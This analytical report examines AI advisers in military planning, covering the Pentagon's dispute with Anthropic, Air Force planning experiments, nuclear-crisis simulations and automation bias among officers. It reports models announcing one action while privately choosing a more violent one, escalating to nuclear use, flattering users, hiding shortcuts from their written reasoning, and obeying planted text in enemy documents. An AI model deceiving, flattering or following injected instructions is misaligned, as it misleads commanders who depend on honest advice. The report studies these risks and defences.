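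The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this dependence a public issue. The department had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, as the court noted in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy required every AI contract to permit "any lawful use".

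Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and the company refused. On 3 March, with the Iran campaign under way, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

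The Pentagon argues that a commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful mission. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who wrote the supporting memorandum, cited Anthropic's power to alter the model's "guardrails" and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

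Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the company also argued it cannot control its models once they run in classified settings. Anthropic further claimed that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety, and that the department had skipped the advance notice required by law.

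On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He answered the point about a kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

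Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, such as sabotage, and not at a contractor openly enforcing limits on the use of its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The fear of a sudden shutdown during an operation looks weak, because a copy of Claude on a closed network will not change unless somebody installs another. The majority's concern about later versions is sounder. The Pentagon's policy of installing every new version within a month makes that concern more serious, because it gives the vendor repeated opportunities to alter how the model behaves. A department that tested one version and kept it for years would need little more from the vendor.

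At the hearing in May, Katsas called Anthropic's model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions also fit Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. A vendor that agrees to "any lawful use" has promised not to object to a mission, but commanders cannot tell from that promise what its model will do.

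NSPM-11 is meant to address the general problem. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also favours buying from several vendors, which makes the loss of any one less damaging. But the instructions and agents that a staff has refined for one model may work differently with another, so a quick replacement needs testing too. Approving a modification also gives little protection unless somebody has tested the modified model.

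On 27 August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law, and the D.C. Circuit said that its ruling did not conflict with that decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation remains in force unless the court acts.

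## Whether large models still fail outside doctrine

A commander needs to know whether a model's advice is sound when the enemy or the terrain differs from what the manual describes. Rule-based advisers often could not give useful advice in such cases.

A large-model adviser doesn't need a specific rule to discuss a patrol's report of infantry in a supposedly impassable forest. But its answer will be fluent whether or not it is right, so the adviser could still be brittle in a way that is harder to see.

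### Planning contests in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has made the most direct comparisons of human and machine planning. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams from industry and the Air Force spend about two weeks building planning tools. The organisers then compare the results with those of military crews working without the tools. MASH, a larger version, links several tools.

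| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Planning for unfamiliar problems on land, at sea, in the air and beyond | About 19 minutes, with 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute, with 97 per cent viable for the best tool |
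| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, choosing a response and planning it | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's estimate |

Accounts of DASH-2 differ on the quality of the software's plans. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the software's plans were not viable. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true if the human plans had as many faults.

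Speed makes such faults harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check all 300.

DASH-3 came close to testing a staff and a machine on the same unfamiliar situation, which nobody did with the planning aids of the 1990s. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to deal with problems such as protecting a disabled warship or investigating a strange electronic signal. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of background, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. The best tool's plans were viable twice as often as the crews'.

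The gap is hard to dismiss, but the conditions favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The 97 per cent score also came from the best of several tools, and without the others' scores it is impossible to tell how a staff would fare with a typical one.

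The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. Although nobody wrote rules, this was still knowledge engineering, because somebody who understood the problem had to prepare the facts. A staff at war would have to do the same with that morning's reports. The weather was also simpler than in reality. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people introduced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

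Two features of the design weaken the results further. The Air Force has not identified the companies, and its accounts refer to algorithms in general as well as to language models, so some of the best planning may have come from other kinds of software. In a DASH experiment that ExecutiveGov describes, the crews first worked without the tools, then used them on a similar scenario. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice.

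Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If each step were 97 per cent reliable and nobody corrected errors, only about two-thirds of plans would be free of errors after all 13 steps. MASH began to test such chains by linking three tools from different companies. Ohlund reports faster decisions in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* but gives no accuracy figures. The Air Force's account of a further DASH in July 2026 also contains no accuracy figures.

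### Officers and models on the same battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), a Greek university study, compared models with officers in a slower-paced test. The researchers gave three models and six officers the same ten battles, with names, dates and places removed. The officers ranged from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. Each model and officer assessed both sides, predicted how the battle would develop and revised the analysis after an unexpected event, such as a supply failure.

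Without knowing who wrote each answer, coders checked it against a list of about 30 facts about the battle. The score combines how many of a participant's statements were correct with how many of the listed facts the participant found, and a perfect score is 1. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893, and the second lieutenants averaged 0.848. Claude 3.7 scored 0.874, OpenAI's o3 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 0.806. The officers were better at judging terrain, especially lines of sight and choke points, while the models were better at tracing how one event would lead to another.

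These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Every participant correctly predicted the winner of every battle, which suggests that the descriptions gave the outcomes away. The scenarios came from a website for players of miniature wargames, and some of the battles never happened, such as a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977. The "facts" about those battles can only be a game designer's idea of what would have happened.

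The researchers also ran each model five times but scored only the fifth run. They say they had fixed this choice in advance and that the fifth run had the most complete reasoning. Every run started from scratch, so there was no reason to expect the fifth to be better. The study is fair evidence that models from early 2025 could analyse a tidy description of a battle about as well as officers could, but it provides little evidence of how well they would analyse an untidy one.

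Exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 produced worse results. In a wargame set in the Pacific, a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and that the players noticed the problem only 30 minutes into the game. In another exercise, about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan.

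Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models by design cannot reason about unprecedented situations, because they extend patterns in existing data. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, cannot support such a general claim. GPT-4o was already more than a year old and predated models trained to work through problems in steps. The students also missed Taiwan, although they were not extending patterns in a training set. *WGSR-Bench*, a wargame test from June 2025, similarly found models at an "early developmental stage" in strategic reasoning, but its example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that newer ones have overtaken. The War College games are more useful for showing how a plan can read well but be impossible to carry out.

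### Simulated nuclear crises

The common fear that large models will recommend escalation in a crisis owes much to two 2024 studies, both of models that staffs no longer use. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in wargames, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of Rivera's models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and Lamparth's could be more aggressive than the experts.

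Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models on 76 crises. In each one, a nuclear-armed state could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model answered each version of each question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more violent behaviour when models competed against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival national leaders in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced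 a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew about the accident.

Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare, and the paper is inconsistent about how it began. The main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, while some of the notes describe them as the model's own choices.

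Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes the contrast between them informative. In Payne's games without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use one time in six. In scenarios with a deadline, it did so in all eight of its games. Those games lasted about 11 turns on average, so a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would have led to it in only one game in five. A model that looks restrained when it answers single questions may therefore behave differently in a long contest with a final turn.

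Payne's games do not show what an adviser would recommend to a real staff. The games had winners, and some of the leaders the models played had a brief to take risks. No people played the same games for comparison. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. But a staff in trouble may well describe a mission, a determined enemy and a time limit to its adviser, and that would resemble one of Payne's games more than a multiple-choice question.

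### What has become of the old causes

Missing knowledge still spoils plans, but less predictably than before. The Army's route-finder of the 1990s always left out bridges, so an officer who knew this could allow for it. A language model's training covers bridges thoroughly, but the model may still leave them out of a particular plan, as Donovan left out the limits on resources.

Such faults are now much easier to repair. In DASH-2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A staff could also use an ordinary program to check every plan against a few fixed rules, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel and whether the bridges will bear the tanks. Rules are good at rejecting physically impossible plans, even though they are poor at producing plans for situations nobody foresaw.

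An enemy who departs from doctrine remains a serious problem for large models. The models in Payne's study generally predicted each other well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts, for instance, were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran to 1,000. But the models failed when a rival's behaviour changed. In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, sometimes acting less violently than it had announced. Gemini cited this record and predicted an all-out conventional effort on the nineteenth turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

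In another game, Claude was close to victory and wrote that "desperation may override those constraints," meaning the constraints on GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons. It still predicted only a nuclear demonstration, and GPT-5.2 won by threatening a strategic strike. An officer who read Claude's reasoning might have noticed the warning, but the forecast alone would have been no more useful than a rule-based adviser's.

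Payne chose these games as illustrations, and at least one of his examples is doubtful. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat shortly before an all-out strike destroyed its side. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 had chosen a "final nuclear warning" and an accident turned it into all-out war, so Gemini's forecast was closer than it seems. People also misjudge opponents whose habits change, so the games show that the weakness persists in large models but not that a human staff would have avoided it.

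There is less evidence about deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, its actions were more violent than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals had a record of this pattern but did not adjust to it. They faced only misleading statements, but an enemy trying to fool a headquarters would also stage physical evidence, such as guns massed in the north to hide an attack in the south.

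A large model can suggest that the guns are decoys even if nobody has written a rule about decoys, because its training text describes many historical deceptions, including the imaginary army that the Allies used in 1944 to make the Germans expect a landing near Calais. This helps only if the model raises the suspicion more often when it is justified, since a warning attached to every report would soon be useless.

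Outdated knowledge has become easier to correct, but no easier to notice. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a small sample of answers and found that a quarter of those advising China cited the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If China abandoned this policy after a model was trained, the model would probably keep citing it until someone gave it the new policy. One current document may be enough, if someone realises it is needed and the model follows it instead of its training.

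### Errors that rules did not make

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make up facts, such as a bridge that does not exist. Rule-based advisers could apply a bad rule, but they did not do this. The most recent military evidence is encouraging. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, where the tools worked from a short, checked set of documents. This evidence is more relevant to a staff than older tests in which models answered general questions from memory.

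The true rate of invented facts could be above zero even though the team found none, and how far above depends on how many plans it examined. If it checked 100, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. People also make false statements. In the study by Doumanas and colleagues, about 8 per cent of Claude's scored statements contradicted the answer key, the lowest share of any participant. A commander needs to know how a model's error rate compares with the staff's own, which armies seldom measure.

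Answers also vary when the situation is unchanged. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 44 per cent of questions.

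The test also encouraged variation, since the researchers left the models' random sampling on and shuffled the order of the options. They had no human answers to compare with, and officers might not answer perfectly consistently either. Even so, a commander would want to know that asking the same question again might change the advice from a conventional response to a nuclear threat. Staffs can check by asking several times and treating widely varying answers as a sign of a hard question. Similar answers do not prove that the advice is good. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

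Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the question saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Nuclear choices rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Naming a different country made more difference. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because nuclear-armed states have different doctrines. But a staff using a model to play the enemy should test it in that role, since its behaviour when advising the staff's own side may be a poor guide.

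The older programs hardly faced the danger of prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text as an instruction. They received reports in a fixed format, so an enemy could falsify the contents but could not give the programs orders. A large model receives its instructions and its source documents as one stretch of text. If an enemy leaves behind a document containing the sentence "Analysts should treat the southern forest as impassable" and the staff's software retrieves it, the model may follow the sentence as an instruction instead of treating it as a claim by the enemy.

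Doumanas and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues that lists prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in text the model reads, among the weaknesses of military language models. The warning is reasonable, but it does not show how often such an attack would succeed against a particular adviser. A staff can use some old defences, such as recording where each document came from and keeping captured material apart from its own orders. It can also prevent a model that reads enemy text from sending commands to other software. These measures limit what planted instructions can do, though a false claim in a captured document may still influence the model's assessment.

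Shared errors matter more as more headquarters use the same few models. Suppose an adviser gets one important question in ten wrong. If two headquarters use advisers whose errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question in 100, and a disagreement will often expose a mistake. If they use the same model on the same reports, both could be wrong on as many as one question in ten.

Variation between runs reduces this risk a little, because two headquarters may get different answers from the same model. Making the model more consistent removes that accidental protection. Buying from several vendors should help, but how much depends on the question. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models and found that 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. No pair did on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was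 against it. A second model's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence on some subjects than on others, and a staff cannot know which without testing.

A shared commercial model would also help an enemy prepare. The enemy could buy access to the same model, describe a planned deception to it and change the details until the model gave the assessment the enemy wanted. This rehearsal would be less accurate without the documents and software that a headquarters adds to the model, but it would still be far easier than obtaining the rules of a secret program from the 1980s.

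### Better models and too few wars

There is good reason to think that most of these failures will shrink as models improve. DASH teams produced useful tools in two weeks, and the faults that evaluators found had ordinary remedies. GPT-4o missed a resource limit in July 2025, and by September the best DASH-3 tool produced plans that accounted for fuel, time and risk and were nearly always viable. The two tasks were different, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress, but the results make it hard to conclude that machine planning has reached a fixed limit.

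More capable models are not necessarily more restrained. Doumanas and colleagues cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which more advanced models escalated and deceived more often. If the instructions reward winning, getting better at winning a simulated crisis may even make a model more willing to take risks. Planning skill and caution about nuclear weapons therefore need separate tests.

Sceptics doubt the evidence about how models would perform in war more than they doubt the models' intelligence. Wilcox and Metcalf stress that war is full of events without precedent, and cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. If each major decision is unlike the last, a model's record on earlier ones is weak evidence of how it will handle the next. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of models in military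 decisions, adds that planning rarely has a single correct answer. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), tests of military models still mainly measure tactical success, such as enemy casualties or ground gained. A model could improve steadily on those measures without getting better at handling unexpected events.

The number of cases needed for a fair test supports the sceptics on large decisions. Suppose an old model gives bad advice in 10 per cent of surprising situations and a new one in 5 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, testers would need more than 400 separate cases for each model, all with outcomes that experts could judge, and no army fights that many comparable campaigns. A corps commander may face one major deception in a career, whereas FRESH had a broken ship to deal with almost every week.

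But much of the advice in a war concerns smaller questions that come up constantly. An air campaign produces thousands of judgements about whether a weapon suits a target, whether an aircraft has the range and whether the records on a building are still correct. If staffs record the mistakes honestly, developers can find and correct the common ones. The shortage of feedback is therefore a strong reason to doubt forecasts of an enemy army's next move, but a weak reason to doubt fuel calculations.

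Simulated opponents could supply some of the missing cases. Payne's 21 games ran to 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, far more than a staff exercise could generate at similar cost. Armies could also assign officers to deceive the adviser and let them ignore their own side's manuals. The players' imagination would still limit such tests, as it limited DARPA's simulated enemy division in 1998. But the tests would at least include an opponent trying to make the adviser fail, and the published accounts of DASH do not mention one.

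The Air Force has begun to move away from problems with clear answers. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says future experiments will involve ambiguous situations with "no perfect answer". Such situations are closer to what a commander faces, and harder to score. The DASH-3 result of 97 per cent depended on evaluators being able to decide which plans were viable. When experienced officers disagree about the best response to an ambiguous attack, a single percentage will hide the disagreement, so the evaluators will also have to publish their reasons.

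## Whether officers over-trust or ignore a fluent adviser

The Air Force's planning contests mostly compared software with people who worked without it. In a headquarters, an officer decides whether to follow the software's advice, so the outcome also depends on the officer accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In experiments in the 1990s, pilots and students often followed a computer's wrong instruction even though better information was available.

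In newer studies, researchers have tested military cadets and members of the public, but with a computer that answered only "friend" or "enemy". Evidence on officers who take advice from a language model matters most here, but what is public is mostly anecdotal. In the Army War College wargame, for example, the players noticed an impossible plan only after half an hour of play.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

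*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learnt to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

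Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

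The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of the recommendations were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The percentages also come from a fitted curve, and few people were at its upper end. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI improved their answers only about half the time when they changed them on the AI's advice, which is no better than chance. Those with the most background did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. Knowing about AI may help people judge when to listen to it, although the same people may simply be better at this kind of puzzle.

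People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. If officers behave the same way, the least skilled will rely most on an adviser whose errors they are least able to catch.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

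| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for age, skill and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which is encouraging. Their training may be the reason, but the researchers could not show that it was. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used chatbots, and the cadets answered three years later. The public's practice scores were also close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the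 whole explanation.

The last row of the table needs more care because its total seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice of any kind, and the paper's total is 516. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, which they call "algorithm aversion". But if the total includes matching advice, a cadet who was right, saw the computer agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice.

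The paper's count of 229 refusals of good advice can be roughly corrected. If half of the 516 recommendations were right, there were 258 good ones. If cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, they would already have had the right answer in about 199 of those rounds. That leaves about 30 real refusals in 59 chances, or roughly half. The same calculation suggests that cadets gave up a right answer for a wrong one 20 times in about 199 chances, or a tenth. These are estimates, and time pressure probably lowered the cadets' accuracy, but they suggest that refusing good advice was still the more common mistake, by a much smaller margin than in the paper.

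Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy, because the recommendations were right or wrong at random in both cases. The cadets could not have known this, and paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it protects a staff only if the testing covered the quality of the advice and not just, say, data security.

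The design probably makes people look more independent than they would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the recommendation first. The airline pilots who saw a computer's route at the start examined the storm less closely than those who drew their own. The test also could not measure omission errors, because it gave participants no chance to miss something the adviser had failed to report.

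### What a page of reasons adds

Neither experiment allowed the computer to give reasons for its advice. A large-model adviser can give a page of them, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate advice with precise coordinates may make operators defer too readily.

The worry about over-trust is reasonable because officers judge the thinking behind a staff paper partly by how well it is written. A confused paragraph often shows where the writer was unsure. A language model can write as smoothly about a bridge it has made up as about one in the records, so officers lose this clue. How much this affects them is still disputed because the aircraft experiments did not test it.

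A model's reasons are also a different kind of evidence from an expert system's rule trace, which listed the rules that had produced the conclusion. The model generates its reasons by the same process as its answer, and they may leave out whatever determined that answer.

For example, an officer might ask an adviser to confirm that a building is military. The adviser could copy the category from a database but write as though it had compared recent photographs. Retraining could make such shortcuts harder to spot. If the developers penalised the model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, it might learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them, and the officer could not tell this from the text. The Pentagon's goal of offering new models within 30 days makes the problem harder to manage, because a staff cannot assume that a new version's reasoning is as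 informative as the last one's.

Written reasons remain useful if officers treat them as claims to check. If a model recommends a route and gives as a reason that "the bridge will bear 60 tonnes", an officer can check that claim whether or not it influenced the recommendation. Checking it tells the officer about the bridge, but little about why the model recommended that route.

### Persuasion and agreement

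A staff wants a sound plan to come with a persuasive case. But if an adviser can argue equally well for good and bad plans, an officer can't judge a plan by how persuasive the adviser is.

Models may also agree too readily with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to be told that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. This is evidence that sycophancy can reach a released product, but the case involved ordinary users, so it doesn't show that current military AI advisers have the same fault.

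A commander who already favours an attack in the south would be especially at risk of over-trusting the model. Telling it to "Confirm that the enemy's reserve is too far north to interfere" invites a different answer from asking "Where is the enemy's reserve, and how soon could it reach the south?" If the model agrees, the commander may treat its answer as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats the commander's own view.

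An easy remedy is for the officer to put the question neutrally or ask the model to argue from the opposite assumption. The Navy's prototype display of the 1990s offered something similar. Officers could select "non-threat" and see what they would have to believe to accept that assessment.

### Eighty-six seconds for each target

Fluency matters more when reviewers are short of time. The Iran campaign opened at a rate of about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which would have given a single reviewer working without a break 86 seconds for each. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave 17 seconds.

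These figures are calculated by division and don't record actual review times, because many people share the work. Ten reviewers each working a 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Giving each target an hour would take 84 reviewers.

The quality of the check matters as much as its length. Suppose, with invented error rates, that 2 per cent of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, which makes 20:

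| Check | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 per cent | 16 | 4 |
| Catches 20 per cent | 4 | 16 |
| Two separate checks, each catching 80 per cent | 19 or 20 | 0 or 1 |
| Two checks that use the same faulty records | 16 | 4 |

In the last row, both reviewers miss the same four errors because neither has a source that would reveal them, so the second signature adds delay without catching any more errors.

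Better advisers can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better adviser can still lead to far fewer deaths by mistake, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose an old adviser gets 100 targets in 1,000 wrong and wary reviewers catch half of these errors, so that 50 get through. If a new one gets 20 wrong and relaxed reviewers catch a fifth, 16 get through.

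That advantage disappears if the staff uses the improvement to strike many more targets with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Most of the 2,000 were presumably not checking targets. But in a large staff, people with other jobs happen to notice some errors, and a staff of 20 has fewer such people.

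Reports about how long reviewers take are unreliable. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats a claim that Israeli officers in Gaza at times spent just 20 seconds verifying a target from Lavender, a system that held information on thousands of Palestinians. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds are probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the choice of threshold mattered more than the individual reviews, and a slower reviewer applying the same threshold would have approved many of the same strikes.

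### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

The site's history explains how the mistake could have happened. Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had been inside the installation's compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

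There is good evidence that the strike was American and that old data contributed to it. In March, the New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry, reported that the data were outdated and that nobody had yet established who failed to verify them. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* traces the coordinates to the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing a person familiar with the finding. These sources are anonymous, but several news organisations published similar accounts. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

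The part that AI played is much less certain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials' statements that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign as a whole. Two further claims about Minab itself come from Bloomberg, at second hand:

- Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
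- Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter.

Erfan's headline blames AI more than his text does, which lists AI as one of four causes. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had instead emphasized human responsibility, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

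These accounts can be reconciled. People may have left a wrong entry in a database, and Maven may then have recommended the site because of it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. The scale of the strikes makes such amplification plausible. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's 1,000 strikes as ten times what was possible before Maven. If one record in 50 is out of date, a force acts on two bad records a day when it strikes 100 targets and 20 when it strikes 1,000.

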